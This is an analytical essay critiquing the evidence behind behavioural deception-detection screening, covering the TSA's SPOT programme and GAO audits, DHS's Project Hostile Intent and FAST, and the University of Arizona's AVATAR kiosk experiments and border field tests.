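The TSA trained its officers to recognise 94 indicators related to stress, fear and deception, and kept most of them secret. Officers worked in pairs, watching the queue and exchanging a few words with passengers. Each indicator carried points, which the officers added up when a passenger's behaviour was unusual for that checkpoint. The TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to assess an average passenger. Its planning documents assumed a rate of 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds, but the agency had no data to support that rate.

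A passenger who reached a set number of points went to referral screening, along with any travelling companions. Screeners patted the passenger down and searched the bags while the behaviour officers checked travel documents, made casual conversation and kept scoring. This took 13 minutes on average. The behaviour officers called the police if the score passed a second, higher threshold or if they found something like a forged document. The police could question the passenger, check for a criminal record, make an arrest or do nothing.

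Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret some of the behaviours differently, even though the points made the procedure look objective. Over two years, officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers took part in no referrals. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than experience, age or any other personal characteristic GAO examined. TSA officials suggested that airports differed in their passengers and in how responsive their police were, which is plausible, but they could not supply the data to test it.

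Vague signs also leave room for prejudice. Five of the 25 officers said colleagues at their airports were profiling passengers. The TSA fired a manager at Newark after its investigators concluded that some profiling had occurred there. In Boston, the department's inspector general found no indication that officers had profiled by race to meet quotas, but found evidence of "appearance profiling". Nobody could check the whole programme for racial profiling because the SPOT database had no field for race.

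GAO also described a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Security officials there questioned passengers chosen for their behaviour more often than passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with people of similar appearance, and they concluded that profiling explained most of the apparent success.

A search could also turn up grounds for suspicion unrelated to behaviour. In August 2009 officers in Philadelphia pulled aside Nicholas George, a 22-year-old who was studying Arabic at college, and found Arabic flash cards and a book critical of American foreign policy in his bag. Police handcuffed and detained him for four hours, and FBI agents questioned him before letting him go without charge. DHS did not explain what the officers had first noticed about him.

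### The 2011 validation study

In May 2010 GAO criticised the TSA for deploying SPOT nationwide without first establishing a scientific basis for it. The TSA's only earlier trial, at New England airports in 2003 and 2004, had tested whether the procedure was practical. DHS had hired a contractor in 2007 to study the scientific basis, and published the results in April 2011.

In the main part of the study, officers at 43 airports screened 23,265 passengers they had selected using SPOT and 71,589 they were supposed to have selected at random. The researchers then compared how many in each group were "high-risk", meaning that they had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or were arrested by police. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify such a passenger, depending on the measure.

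Random selection was the right comparison, because any thorough search will turn up some offenders. But GAO found that the two groups had not gone through the same process. Suppose that a passenger needs six points for a referral and ten before officers call the police (the real thresholds are secret). A passenger selected by SPOT would need only four more points for a police call, while one selected at random might need all ten. This difference alone would lead to more police calls, and therefore more arrests, in the SPOT group.

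Everyone arrested from the random group had fraudulent documents or prohibited or illegal items. Most of those arrested from the SPOT group had neither, and police held them for outstanding warrants, public drunkenness, suspected illegal entry or disorderly conduct. Police usually discover a warrant when they run a check, and officers called the police far less often for the random group, so warrants in that group were probably more likely to go unnoticed.

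The officers also knew how each passenger had been chosen, and may have searched the random group less carefully. Some of the selection was not random. At one airport, officers called out numbers that came into their heads, such as "seven", and stopped the seventh passenger. Local officials elsewhere excluded types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. The contractor inspected only 17 of the 43 airports, nine of them in the last two months of the study, too late to correct much. The timing also differed between the groups, with 61 per cent of the random group screened between July and September, compared with 33 per cent of the SPOT group.

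The scoring problem mainly affects the arrest figures. SPOT officers may have been better than chance at picking out people with forged papers or contraband, since both groups had their bags searched, but the study could not establish this because the officers knew which group they were searching. GAO called the results inconclusive.

The other part of the study used 247,630 earlier referrals to test which signs were associated with high-risk passengers. The contractor reported that 14 of 41 signs were. GAO reran the analysis on the full set of records and found 18, but it also found 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out to be low-risk. DHS called this result misleading and blamed GAO's statistical methods.

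GAO's result is less damaging than it sounds, because everyone in the data had already scored enough points for a referral. Passengers without the more telling signs must have reached that score through weaker ones, so even a meaningless sign could appear to be associated with innocence. The records were also poor, because until 2010 the database could hold only eight behaviours per passenger. GAO itself considered the records too unreliable for this kind of analysis.

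DHS said an independent committee agreed that SPOT was much better than random screening. The committee's 12 members had met for one day. For security reasons, the TSA had not let them see the list of signs, the data or the full report, and several members said this made their task harder.

### What the arrests can show

Meanwhile, the TSA judged SPOT largely by arrests. From January 2006 to November 2009, according to Scientific American, officers referred more than 232,000 people for extra screening and police arrested 1,710 of them. GAO counted about 61,000 referrals at 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. In about 8,700 of these cases officers called the police, who arrested 365 people, or 0.6 per cent of those referred for screening. The database listed the reasons for arrest as false documents, immigration offences, warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other".

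Drogin (2010) reported in *'Mal-intent' may be the future of security* that an earlier GAO count included the arrests of about 1,100 people, none of which led to a terrorism charge. TSA officials said in 2013 that air marshals had passed 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies so that those agencies could look for links with terrorism. But those agencies rarely, if ever, told the TSA what they found.

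This does not prove that SPOT failed, because there may have been no attackers to catch. But JASON had already argued that the arrests are not evidence of success, since a man with an outstanding warrant has reason to fear a uniformed officer even if he plans no attack. JASON also pointed out that an arrest does not establish that guilt caused the behaviour that drew attention. Someone with a warrant may fidget because he is late. A count of arrests also leaves out everyone the officers failed to stop.

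Drogin reports that screeners failed to pick out 16 travellers whom investigators later linked to failed plots in New York and Virginia, training in Pakistan or attacks abroad. These travellers may not have been planning anything on the day they flew, so even a perfect detector of immediate hostile intent might have let them pass. But the TSA also wanted SPOT to find people with connections to terrorist networks, and by that standard the screeners should have picked them out.

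When asked for evidence, Carl Maccario, a TSA analyst who helped create SPOT, cited the 2008 arrest of Kevin Brown at Orlando airport. Brown was carrying items that officers took for pipe bomb parts. He successfully argued that they were fuel bottles, and received three years' probation for bringing a flammable substance onto an aircraft. Witnesses said he had been rocking back and forth, which an untrained observer might also have noticed.

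A direct way to test the method would be to send people posing as terrorists through a checkpoint. Ekman rejected that as "totally bogus", because actors do not face the same stakes as terrorists and are unlikely to show the same emotions. His position leaves hardly any way to find out whether the method works.

### The department's reply and the 2017 audit

In 2013 GAO recommended that the TSA limit spending on behaviour detection until it had scientific evidence that the signs worked. DHS refused. It said that its supporting research was often unpublished for security reasons, that GAO had ignored what passengers told officers, and that cuts could weaken other layers of airport security. GAO answered that the TSA had never measured what SPOT contributed to those layers. It added that officers mostly spoke with passengers after selecting them, and that passengers were free not to answer.

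DHS also argued that research on lying was irrelevant because SPOT looked for fear and stress and did not try to identify liars or terrorists. It cited a 2008 National Research Council report, which found that the link between behaviour and mental states was strongest for simple emotions and weak for deception. This makes it more plausible that officers could detect fear, since people can often see that someone is frightened. But DHS also needed evidence that frightened passengers were more dangerous than calm ones. The report also found no scientific consensus that behavioural surveillance was ready for use in counterterrorism.

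The TSA shortened its list to 36 signs, and when GAO asked what research supported them, it cited 178 sources. By GAO's count, which Techdirt quotes, 137 of these were news or opinion pieces. Only three provided valid evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*, which gives the way a person swallows as an example of a cue. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) concluded that 28 of the 36 signs had no valid evidence, leaving eight supported by the three valid sources.

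BuzzFeed reported that the programme then cost $186 million and had about 2,400 officers. The same year, GAO noted that the TSA had data on how well its baggage screening and explosives dogs worked but none for behaviour detection, and advised it to keep limiting funding for behaviour detection. The TSA dropped the name SPOT but continued behaviour detection. In August 2017 it began training screeners on the 36 signs under the name Optimized Behavior Detection, according to HSToday.

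### Project Hostile Intent

A computer might at least be consistent where officers disagreed about what they saw. In Project Hostile Intent, DHS planned to film passengers, without sound, while a screener questioned them. Software would analyse the footage for signs of deception and silently prompt the screener to ask more. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Experimental Testing of Project Hostile Intent Technology* (2008), researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo had tested the software in a laboratory in 2006 and 2007. DHS next planned to film everyone passing through one secondary screening area at an airport, with the prompt switched off, and compare the software's analysis with the interview results.

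Drogin reports that by 2010 the division responsible had spent nearly $20 million on microexpressions and its researchers were examining 275 videos of test interviews frame by frame. A ten-minute video has 18,000 frames, so people could not do this at a checkpoint. Ekman, whose ideas had inspired much of this work, called it "a waste of time" because not everyone who intends harm shows a microexpression. The department later started another project to find out whether the signs could "be reliably observed", according to DHS's *Centralized Hostile Intent Privacy Impact Assessment*, although officers had already been using such signs at airports for years.

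### FAST and the theory of malintent

FAST, a separate DHS project, began in 2007 and had cost $20 million by June 2010. It was closer to a polygraph without wires. Cameras recorded pupil size, blinking and the direction of gaze, a laser radar called BioLIDAR measured heartbeat and breathing, and a thermal camera measured skin temperature. The researchers also tested a balance board from a Nintendo games console to detect fidgeting. Software would combine the readings and alert a guard.

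The theory came from the psychologists Daniel and Jennifer Martin, who proposed that "malintent", the intention to cause harm, changes how a person responds to particular questions or images. "There is no terrorist cue," Daniel Martin told Drogin. The test measured the change in a person's readings when a guard asked a relevant question, so a grandmother afraid of flying should cause no alarm. This resembles the comparison question test and has the same weakness, because an innocent traveller may also react to a question about bombs. A DHS spokesman, John Verrico, said operators would also watch for people who showed no response, in case they had trained themselves to hide it. Treating both a strong reaction and no reaction as suspicious makes the theory very hard to disprove.

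In a later phase, the developers planned to replace the questions with sounds or pictures, possibly of a known terrorist. That would make FAST more like a recognition test, but many innocent passengers would also recognise a famous terrorist.

DHS tested a prototype on 140 volunteers in September 2008, according to Infowarrior's *DHS/TSA "Pre-Crime" Scanner*. In These Times' *Uncle Sam’s ‘Mal-intent’* describes a test that year in which researchers again simulated guilt, giving each volunteer one of three roles: no malintent, malintent without a device, or malintent while smuggling a "disruptive device" past the sensors.

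Officials gave several accuracy figures over the next three years:

| When | Stated accuracy |
|---|---|
| September 2008 | 78% for malintent, 80% for deception |
| May 2010 | "mid-70s" |
| Before the 2011 field test | up to 81%, with sensors touching the body |
| May 2011 | around 70% |

*'Pre-crime' detector shows promise* (The Kurzweil Library, 2008) contains the first figures. The 81 per cent comes from a DHS document that listed improving the signals from non-contact sensors as one of the remaining tasks. The figures show no sign of improvement, but the tests may have differed too much for any trend to be meaningful.

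Robert Burns, who managed FAST, said it performed significantly better than chance or trained people. That is hard to judge without separate accuracy rates for the hostile and harmless volunteers. If the 2008 researchers divided volunteers equally among the three roles, two of which were hostile, a machine that labelled everyone hostile would have been right 67 per cent of the time. Even if FAST was right about 78 per cent of each group, it would flag 22 per cent of innocent passengers, nearly three times the share that the makers of the Cogito booth reported.

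The Martins and their colleagues had published one peer-reviewed study by 2010. Among 40 native Arabic-speaking men, they found a connection between the intention to deceive and the way the heartbeat varies with breathing. An intention to deceive is quite different from an intention to kill, and Daniel Martin himself said the team had "years yet to go".

Scientists who knew the work were divided. Gary Berntson, a psychologist at Ohio State University, said he had started out very sceptical but had come to consider the work "cutting-edge". Ekman thought the team was doing the best job possible but that FAST would probably not work in the field. Raskin saw no way to infer an intention to do harm from a stress reaction. Bella DePaulo, who studies lying, pointed out that researchers test people who tell little lies, and asked how anyone could test for the state of mind of someone about to blow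 up a plane.

The first field tests of FAST ended in March 2011. Weinberger, in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S*, reported that they took place at a large venue in the north-eastern United States that was not an airport. DHS kept the location secret to avoid influencing later tests. When testing FAST, DHS planned to tell some of the people passing through to carry out a "disruptive act".

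The British psychologist Tom Ormerod welcomed the attempt to collect evidence before the government committed to using the machine, which the TSA had not done with SPOT. But he doubted that people playing a role resembled terrorists, and noted that even an iris scan at immigration raises the heart rate of most legitimate travellers. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists expected so many false positives that the system would be unworkable in a busy airport.

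DHS refused to release the results of the FAST field test, according to EPIC, a privacy group that obtained documents about the programme through freedom of information requests. EPIC also complained that DHS had run the test without a new privacy assessment. DHS completed one that December, nine months after the test.

FAST has no clear end date. EPIC noticed new contracting activity in 2014 and sued DHS for documents about the programme in February 2015. DHS handed over the last batch that May. The department had hoped to put the sensors in front of airport queues, but they do not seem to have got beyond testing.

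## The AVATAR kiosk and its laboratory tests

FAST still needed a person to ask the questions. Jay Nunamaker's group at the University of Arizona set out to automate the interviewer as well. Its kiosk, the Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time (AVATAR), shows an animated face that questions people while sensors record their voice, eyes and movements. DHS, the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation helped pay for the research. Derrick and Nunamaker's *Avatar-based Kiosk with Interpersonal Sensors* describes an early prototype that they hoped to test in job interviews and at border crossings. Apart from trials in Nogales, Bucharest and Canada, the evidence for AVATAR comes from experiments in which volunteers pretended to be guilty.

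### How the kiosk works

Nunamaker, Burgoon and colleagues' patent application *Embedded Conversational Agent-Based Kiosk for Automated Interviewing* (2013) describes the design in detail. A traveller scans a passport or visa and then answers the face's questions aloud. A microphone records the voice, and a video camera films the traveller's face and posture. An infrared eye tracker below the screen measures the pupils and records where the traveller is looking about 33 times a second. The group also experimented with a thermal camera and with a laser that picks up the pulse in the neck.

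One officer could supervise five kiosks from a tablet. The tablet shows a low, medium or high risk rating beside each answer, and the officer can look up the reason, such as "increased stress or arousal in voice". The officer still decides what to do, because the group thought detecting hostile intent was too complex to automate completely.

The designers expect lying to affect the body and behaviour. Fear tightens the muscles around the larynx, which raises the pitch of the voice. Making up a story takes mental effort, so a liar may hesitate, stumble or speak less clearly. A familiar or false detail should draw the eyes by triggering the orienting response, which the concealed information test also relies on. The group also uses a theory, developed by its member Judee Burgoon with David Buller, that liars watch their listener and try to control their own words, behaviour and appearance.

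These ideas can lead to opposite predictions. A frightened liar's voice should rise, but a self-controlled one may keep it level. Inventing an answer takes time, but Elkins, Sun and colleagues point out in *The face of an imposter* that a liar reciting a memorised birthplace may answer faster than an honest person who has to think. They conclude that no single sign gives away every liar, and that a model should never mix different kinds of lie. Their position is more defensible than the claims of the companies selling voice analysers. It also means that a model built to catch people with false identities can't be assumed to catch drug smugglers.

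AVATAR compares a person's readings with their own baseline, as a polygraph examiner does. The software takes a reading during a harmless opening question, such as "What is your full name?", and subtracts it from the later readings. This removes lasting differences between people, such as a naturally hoarse voice, but not the effects of impatience or growing nerves. At a real border, someone travelling on a stranger's passport would already be lying when they gave their name, so the software would compare their later lies with a baseline recorded during a lie.

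### The case for a machine interviewer

Some human interviewers are friendly and others aggressive, and the same officer's manner may change during the day. Elkins, Derrick and Gariup (2012), in *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*, argue that people respond in kind, so an angry officer can provoke the distress that a screening system is designed to detect. AVATAR asks every traveller the same questions in the same order and the same way, so an interviewer's mood cannot explain differences in their reactions. The designers can also add languages.

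Consistency is the designers' best argument for the kiosk, and the history of screening supports it. Polygraph examiners can influence a result through their wording and emphasis, and some TSA behaviour officers referred many passengers while others referred none. But a consistent test can still be invalid. The kiosk may mistake a traveller's distress about a missed connection for deception, and if its decision rule is bad, it will apply that rule to everyone.

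The patent application also describes a kiosk that would be less consistent. Its software would classify each answer and use the result to choose the next question from a script the group wrote with help from polygraph examiners. Two travellers could then have quite different interviews, and an early false alarm could lead to harder questions and more stress. The group's experiments mostly avoided this problem by using a fixed list of questions.

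Nunamaker, Derrick and colleagues (2011), in *Embodied conversational agent-based kiosk for automated interviewing*, reported three experiments, which the patent application describes in more detail. The first tested how people responded to different animated interviewers. In it, 88 people packed a bag and answered 16 questions from four animated faces (male and female, neutral and smiling). At one point, everyone heard a scripted accusation of lying ("I am detecting deception in your responses"). The volunteers found the male faces more powerful and expert, and the female and smiling faces more likeable. Smiling did not make a face seem more trustworthy. The experiment did not test lie detection, but it showed that the choice of face affects how travellers will feel about the interview. The group later used the neutral male face with border guards, who said that it made them nervous.

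### Voices, fake bombs and a stolen ring

The 2011 paper's second experiment tested the voice. A professional examiner interviewed 220 people, who could earn $20 on top of their $15 fee by seeming honest. A teleprompter hidden from the examiner showed them whether to lie or tell the truth. Some of the 13 questions were neutral ("Is today Sunday?") and others awkward ("Did you ever take anything from a place where you worked?"). The researchers disqualified 18 people for not following directions, and could analyze only 81 of the other 202 because of background noise and poor recordings.

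Awkward questions raised the pitch of the volunteers' voices, as expected. But their pitch was lower when they lied than when they told the truth, by an amount that depended on the quality of the voice. The group suggested that telling the truth had been more stressful, because the experimenters had authorised the lies and little depended on them. That may be right, but a kiosk that treated a high voice as a sign of lying would probably have done badly with these volunteers. The group nevertheless concluded that pitch alone could alert a kiosk to both stress and deception.

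In the third experiment, the kiosk itself interviewed 29 European border guards. Sixteen of them had assembled a fake bomb and packed it in a bag, while the other 13 had packed only clothes. The kiosk asked whether anyone had given them a prohibited item to carry, so only the bomb makers had to lie. The bomb makers' average vocal pitch was no different from the others', but their pitch varied 25 per cent more within their answers, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

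The recordings look doubtful. The 29 guards, 22 of them men, had an average pitch of 338 hertz, which the group attributed to nerves. In the previous experiment, the average was 129 hertz for men and 201 for women. Nerves are unlikely to raise a mostly male group's pitch so far above the usual female pitch, so a measurement fault seems more likely.

A separate experiment tracked the eyes of 30 border guards and 11 students. Some built the fake bomb, and all then looked at a picture of it with a few parts missing. The builders spent 29 per cent of the time looking at the altered area, compared with 13 per cent for the others, and their pupils widened more. A simple decision rule using both measures classified 36 of the 41 people correctly, or 88 per cent. The group appears to have derived the rule from the same 41 people they tested it on.

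This was in effect a concealed information test, and it has that test's main limitation. The builders recognised a particular device, so airport screeners would need a picture of the device a traveller had made.

In the group's mock crime, guilty volunteers stole a diamond ring from a cash box in a receptionist's desk, while innocent ones waited in the office. Anyone who convinced a professional interviewer of their innocence earned a substantial bonus. Each volunteer repeated lists of cash box colours, objects in the drawer and types of ring, while the laser measured whether their heart slowed after the item that matched the theft. The researchers had to discard 21 of the 87 laser recordings, which left 30 guilty and 36 innocent volunteers.

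| Who or what judged | Guilty people caught | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Laser, ring question only | 77% | 42% |
| Laser, all three questions | 33% | 8% |
| Interviewer | 70% | 28% |
| Interviewer, or laser on all three questions | 90% | 31% |

The laser alone was less accurate overall than the interviewers. Flagging everyone picked out by either the interviewer or the laser caught six more guilty people than the interviewers did alone, and flagged only one more innocent person. This is more encouraging than the airport study of thermal cameras, where the camera added nothing to the interviewers' judgement. But it was the best of eight combinations that Nunamaker and colleagues list, and they do not report testing it on new people. Elsewhere, the patent application gives a detection rate of about 90 per cent for sensors combined with human judgement, but that passage omits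 that nearly a third of innocent people might also be flagged.

### The border guard experiment of 2012

The kiosk's most impressive result came from a workshop on passport control. Monica Gariup, one of the researchers, worked for Frontex, the European Union's border agency. Thirty-seven border guards from 19 European countries took part, along with two officers from the American and Canadian border agencies.

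Four of the guards, two men and two women, played imposters. In an earlier survey, they had been the most confident that they could lie without being caught. In the scenario, each had obtained the genuine visa of a lookalike with the same name and planned to get past the kiosk and plant a bomb at a reception. The day before the test, the researchers told the imposters to check their visas and note that the date and place of birth were false. The four also met secretly in the reception room to discuss the bomb scare. Everyone else had a correct visa and instructions to behave normally.

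Each person scanned the visa, chose one of five languages and answered the kiosk's questions, which covered in turn:

1. the person's full name
2. their place of birth
3. any goods to declare
4. the reason for the trip
5. the visa itself, which appeared for 15 seconds so that the person could study it
6. whether the details on the visa were right (it appeared for another 15 seconds)
7. whether the visa belonged to them

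Elkins and colleagues compared the imposters with the other participants on eight measures taken at question six. Six measures showed no reliable difference: average pitch, variation in pitch, average loudness, variation in loudness, variation in voice quality, and pupil size. The researchers kept the other two.

When the imposters answered questions about their identity, their average voice quality (how much of the voice is clear tone rather than noise) was about 2.5 decibels lower than on the first question. For the others, it fell by about 0.5 decibels. The imposters also looked at the date of birth for longer, averaging 29.7 compared with 14.0 for the others.

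A program then built a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, from these two measures. The tree classified people as imposters if their voice quality had fallen by at least 2.54 decibels or if they looked at the date of birth for longer than a set limit. It caught all four imposters and wrongly flagged two other people. Using voice quality alone had required a looser limit, which flagged many more innocent people.

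The researchers reported an accuracy of 94.47 per cent in an analysis of 38 people. The figure is probably a misprint for 94.74 per cent, which is the accuracy with two errors among 38. Since 34 of the 38 were innocent, classifying everyone as innocent would have been 89 per cent accurate.

The detection rate sounds better, but it is based on only four imposters. A kiosk that caught just 40 per cent of imposters would catch all four in about one test in 40, so the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 100 per cent. To raise the lower end to 90 per cent, the kiosk would have had to catch about 35 imposters without missing one. The false positive rate of two out of 34, or 6 per cent, is also uncertain, with an interval from about 1 to 20 per cent.

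Even these intervals are generous, because they assume the rules were fixed in advance. The researchers first picked the best two of eight measures, then the program set its limits to fit these 38 people, and they report no held-out test. With eight meaningless and unrelated measures, the chance of at least one reaching the usual standard of significance is about one in three, but the chance of two or more is only about 6 per cent, so luck is not the most obvious explanation for both findings. Still, choosing measures and limits this way tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

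The gaze result is particularly weak. The standard deviation of the imposters' readings (35.6) was larger than their average, so at least one of the four must have had a reading above 60. The published figures would fit one imposter at about 83 and the other three at about 12, slightly below the average for innocent people. Nunamaker and colleagues give the readings in seconds, which cannot be right because the visa was on the screen for only 30 seconds in total.

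The researchers found a significant difference (p = 0.028) using a test that requires readings to be equally spread out in both groups. In the bomb experiment, the research group had used Welch's test, which does not require this. Applied to the published averages and spreads, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.44, which is no evidence of a difference.

Even a reliable difference in gaze might have had little to do with deceit. The researchers had told the imposters where the error was, and people who know where an error is tend to look at it. An honest traveller who noticed a misprinted birthday would probably do the same. The researchers could have checked this by giving some innocent guards a visa with a misprint and pointing out the misprint beforehand. A real imposter with a borrowed passport might also have no single false detail to look at, because everything on it belongs to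 someone else.

The voice result does not have this problem, but it has others. The imposters were the most confident liars in the room, had rehearsed a plot and had a part to play, so they differed from their colleagues in more than lying. The result also conflicts with the group's earlier work. In the experiment with 81 volunteers, people who reported more stress had higher voice quality, whereas here the researchers blamed stress for the gradual fall in everyone's. The other measures were not much more consistent:

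| Measure | Earlier experiments | Border guards, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | Lower in lies; no difference in bomb makers | No difference |
| Variation in pitch | Higher in bomb makers | No difference |
| Voice quality | Higher in people who felt stressed | Lower in imposters |
| Pupils | Widened more in bomb makers | No difference |
| Gaze | Longer on the altered part of a picture | Longer on the false date |

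The group could reply that the situations differed and that it never expected one sign to work in all of them. If so, every new use of the kiosk needs its own experiment, with enough liars (more than four) to establish which signs matter there.

Elkins and colleagues acknowledged some of these weaknesses. They called the scenario limited, said that the kiosk still had to be compared with human judgement, and warned that the sample was too small to draw conclusions about gender, language or culture. The patent application, filed the following January, omitted that warning and said that the guards' diversity "suggests" these factors had not affected the results.

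The experiment supports the modest conclusion that a kiosk can interview people in several languages, record usable signals and produce a rule that separates four role-playing imposters from most of their colleagues. If the kiosk worked as well at a real border where one traveller in 1,000 was an imposter, it would flag all ten imposters among 10,000 travellers, but also nearly 600 other people. Only about one in 60 of those flagged would be an imposter.

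### Rigid posture and concealed knowledge

Other members of the group worked on a kiosk closer to the concealed information test. *Automated Human Screening for Detecting Concealed Knowledge* (Twyman, 2012) proposed measuring how still people keep, because someone who recognises a threatening detail may briefly freeze. This fits the finding that liars tend to move their hands and feet less.

*A Rigidity Detection System for Automated Credibility Assessment* (Twyman, Elkins and colleagues, 2014) reports that rigidity turned up unexpectedly in a concealed information test. The researchers then built a system to measure it automatically from video and found it again in a second experiment, so it is better supported than a pattern noticed once in a long list of measurements. However, two groups can still overlap a great deal when their averages differ, and some honest travellers will stand stiffly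 because they are cold, shy or in pain.

Twyman also tested the eyes, again with volunteers who packed a fake bomb and tried to get it past a kiosk. Twyman, Lowry and colleagues reported positive results in *Autonomous Scientifically Controlled Screening Systems for Detecting Information Purposely Concealed by Individuals* (2014), and suggested using such kiosks to look for hidden weapons, leaks of classified information, fraud and even the use of particular consumer products. In his dissertation, Twyman had seen potential in the kiosk, provided it used a tightly controlled format such as the concealed information test.

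By 2017 Twyman was developing a new kiosk at Missouri University of Science and Technology. The University of Missouri System's *screening for trouble* reported his view that it was faster and more successful than security at most American airports, with a 90 per cent success rate in under four minutes. That figure does not give the false positive rate, and it is hard to compare with airport security because nobody knows how many dangerous passengers the checkpoints miss.

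No single measure had proved reliable, so the group hoped that several together would do better. *Robustness of Multiple Indicators in Automated Screening Systems for Deception Detection* (Twyman, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2015) tested this in a large experiment in which some people tried to defeat the system. It concluded that combining measures might improve accuracy, but only if the software could compensate for such attempts. *Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Deception Detection* (Elkins, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2017) used skin responses in another mock crime to confirm that an interview with the animated face can arouse people. Much of the theory behind AVATAR depends on such arousal, though truthful people can show it too.

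The group also tried to answer the complaint that its volunteers had no reason to care. For the experiment in *The face of an imposter*, the researchers recruited 90 people in the Netherlands for a mock security check before a football match and told 30 of them to claim to support their team's rival. They hoped this would feel like a real betrayal to "hooligans". But the volunteers rated themselves only 3.1 out of 7 as fans on average, and most said they would not take part in any violence, so many of the 30 probably found the lie easy enough to tell.

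Elkins and colleagues had not yet calculated how well software could tell the groups apart. They noted that most sensors work best directly in front of a person, where only two or three can fit, and that each extra sensor adds cost and complexity. They judged that combining several sensors in real time at working checkpoints was still "many years" away.

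## AVATAR at the border: Nogales, Bucharest and Canada

By the end of 2011, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose officers staff American border crossings, was willing to try the Arizona group's kiosk on real travellers. CBP runs trusted traveller programmes that let approved people use faster lanes. Applicants fill in an online form, the agency checks them against criminal, immigration and terrorist databases, and an officer then interviews them in person. There were too few officers to meet demand, and each could manage only eight to ten interviews a day.

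The interview looked easy to automate because officers asked everyone the same 20 questions, many of which needed only a yes or no. The group hoped a bank of kiosks could eventually ask the questions, so officers would need to follow up only on answers the software flagged.

### Two tests in Nogales

The group put one kiosk in an office at a border crossing in Nogales, Arizona, in December 2011 and brought an improved version in August 2012. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, reports 258 interviews, 134 in the first test and 124 in the second. The total probably includes some that stopped early, because the first version ended the interview when an applicant gave a disqualifying answer. The researchers had hoped for more than 1,000 interviews in the second test alone, according to Scientific American's *Avatar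 Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station*. But the kiosk stood in a working office, so only one officer a day could use it, and the group had to remove it for lack of space.

The researchers had only six weeks to prepare the first test, so they left out the eye tracker and the other sensors and relied on voice analysis, which was relatively easy to add. The software compared each answer with the applicant's own baseline. On the officer's tablet, an answer appeared in green if the voice was normal, orange if one measure was unusual and red if more than one was. Officers found four risk levels too many, so the second version used green, yellow and red.

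The group had originally proposed to determine the kiosk's "performance and accuracy". With one kiosk and so little time, the researchers tested only whether it could work in a real enrolment centre and whether people would accept it. They left the accuracy of the flags to later studies. The kiosk's results did not affect anyone's application, and every applicant still had an ordinary interview with an officer.

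| | First test | Second test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants interviewed | 134 | 124 |
| Answers rated low risk | 66% | 61% |
| Answers rated medium or medium-high risk | 31% | 35% |
| Answers rated high risk | 3% | 4% |

In the second test, the software flagged 617 of 1,577 answers, an average of about five per applicant. In one interview it flagged 16 of 21 answers.

Nobody established how many of the flagged answers were lies. But these applicants had already passed the database checks, and officers rejected few people at the interview stage, so they are unlikely to have lied in more than a third of their answers. Most of the flags were probably false alarms if taken as signs of lying. Elkins told Scientific American that the kiosk was designed only to pick out changes in the voice that an officer might want to ask about, not to indicate lying. If so, the flags are useful only when the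 follow-up questions reveal something, and Nunamaker and colleagues do not describe a case in which they did.

The researchers wrote that the software flagged "very large deviations" from a person's normal voice, but this is hard to reconcile with its flagging a third of all answers. The mix of colours in the first test is also close to what chance would produce. The researchers did not state how many voice measures they used, but as an illustration, two unrelated measures that each looked unusual 19 per cent of the time would turn about 31 per cent of answers orange and between 3 and 4 per cent red. If stress had disturbed several measures at once, red answers should have been more common.

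The researchers also checked whether the kiosk flagged some groups of applicants more often than others. The proportion of flagged answers was similar for American and Mexican citizens, and for people interviewed in English and in Spanish. They concluded that the kiosk had shown no cultural bias. However, software that flagged answers at random would pass the same check. A kiosk could also flag two groups equally often but be wrong about one of them much more often, and detecting that would require knowing which answers were deceptive.

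### Noise, language and height

The kiosk could recognise only three words: "yes", "no" and "repeat". Observers noted many times when the software registered an applicant's yes as a no, or the reverse. It sometimes mistook background noise, or a remark such as "That's a good question", for an answer. Many people began speaking before the microphone was on. The researchers improved the software for the second test, but one woman still had to repeat herself nearly a dozen times before the interview was abandoned. These problems arose in a closed office, and the researchers warned that if several kiosks stood side by side, each might need its own room.

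The first version spoke only English, which shut out many applicants at a crossing on the Mexican border. When the researchers added Spanish, 47 per cent of applicants chose it. Some people were also too tall or too short for the kiosk. The researchers did not use the eye tracker, which would have needed a screen that moved up and down.

Some of the questions were confusing. One Mexican citizen stopped to ask whether the United States counted as a foreign country, and women who had changed their surnames when they married were unsure whether they had "used any other names". This confusion could also affect who was flagged. Elkins had explained that a pause might mean someone was inventing an answer, but an honest person puzzling over a badly worded question also pauses. Comparing people with their own baseline does not help, because the confusion arises only at that question.

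### How officers and applicants reacted

The officers mostly ignored the flags. Some did not know the tablet application existed, and nobody had formally trained them to use it. One thought "voice quality", which the software used as a possible sign of stress, meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer. Officers who had learned to watch for behavioural signs sometimes disregarded the voice analysis. Officers also often told applicants how to respond, which would have made any measurement of accuracy unreliable.

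The kiosk did not save much work either. Some officers interviewed applicants themselves before sending them to the kiosk, so those applicants answered the questions twice. Officers also had to tap on each flagged answer to see why the software had flagged it, perhaps a dozen times per interview. The researchers had tested only one kiosk and did not claim to have measured any saving. But if an officer must follow up five answers per applicant, a bank of kiosks would reduce the backlog much less than they hoped.

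Applicants were more welcoming. Nunamaker and colleagues reported that nobody in the first test refused to take part or hesitated to talk to a machine. One woman called the system "cool", another called it "creepy", and a third seemed worried that it was a lie detector. Participation was voluntary, but the officer who asked applicants to try the kiosk worked for the agency they wanted a permit from. The absence of refusals is therefore weak evidence that ordinary travellers would accept the system.

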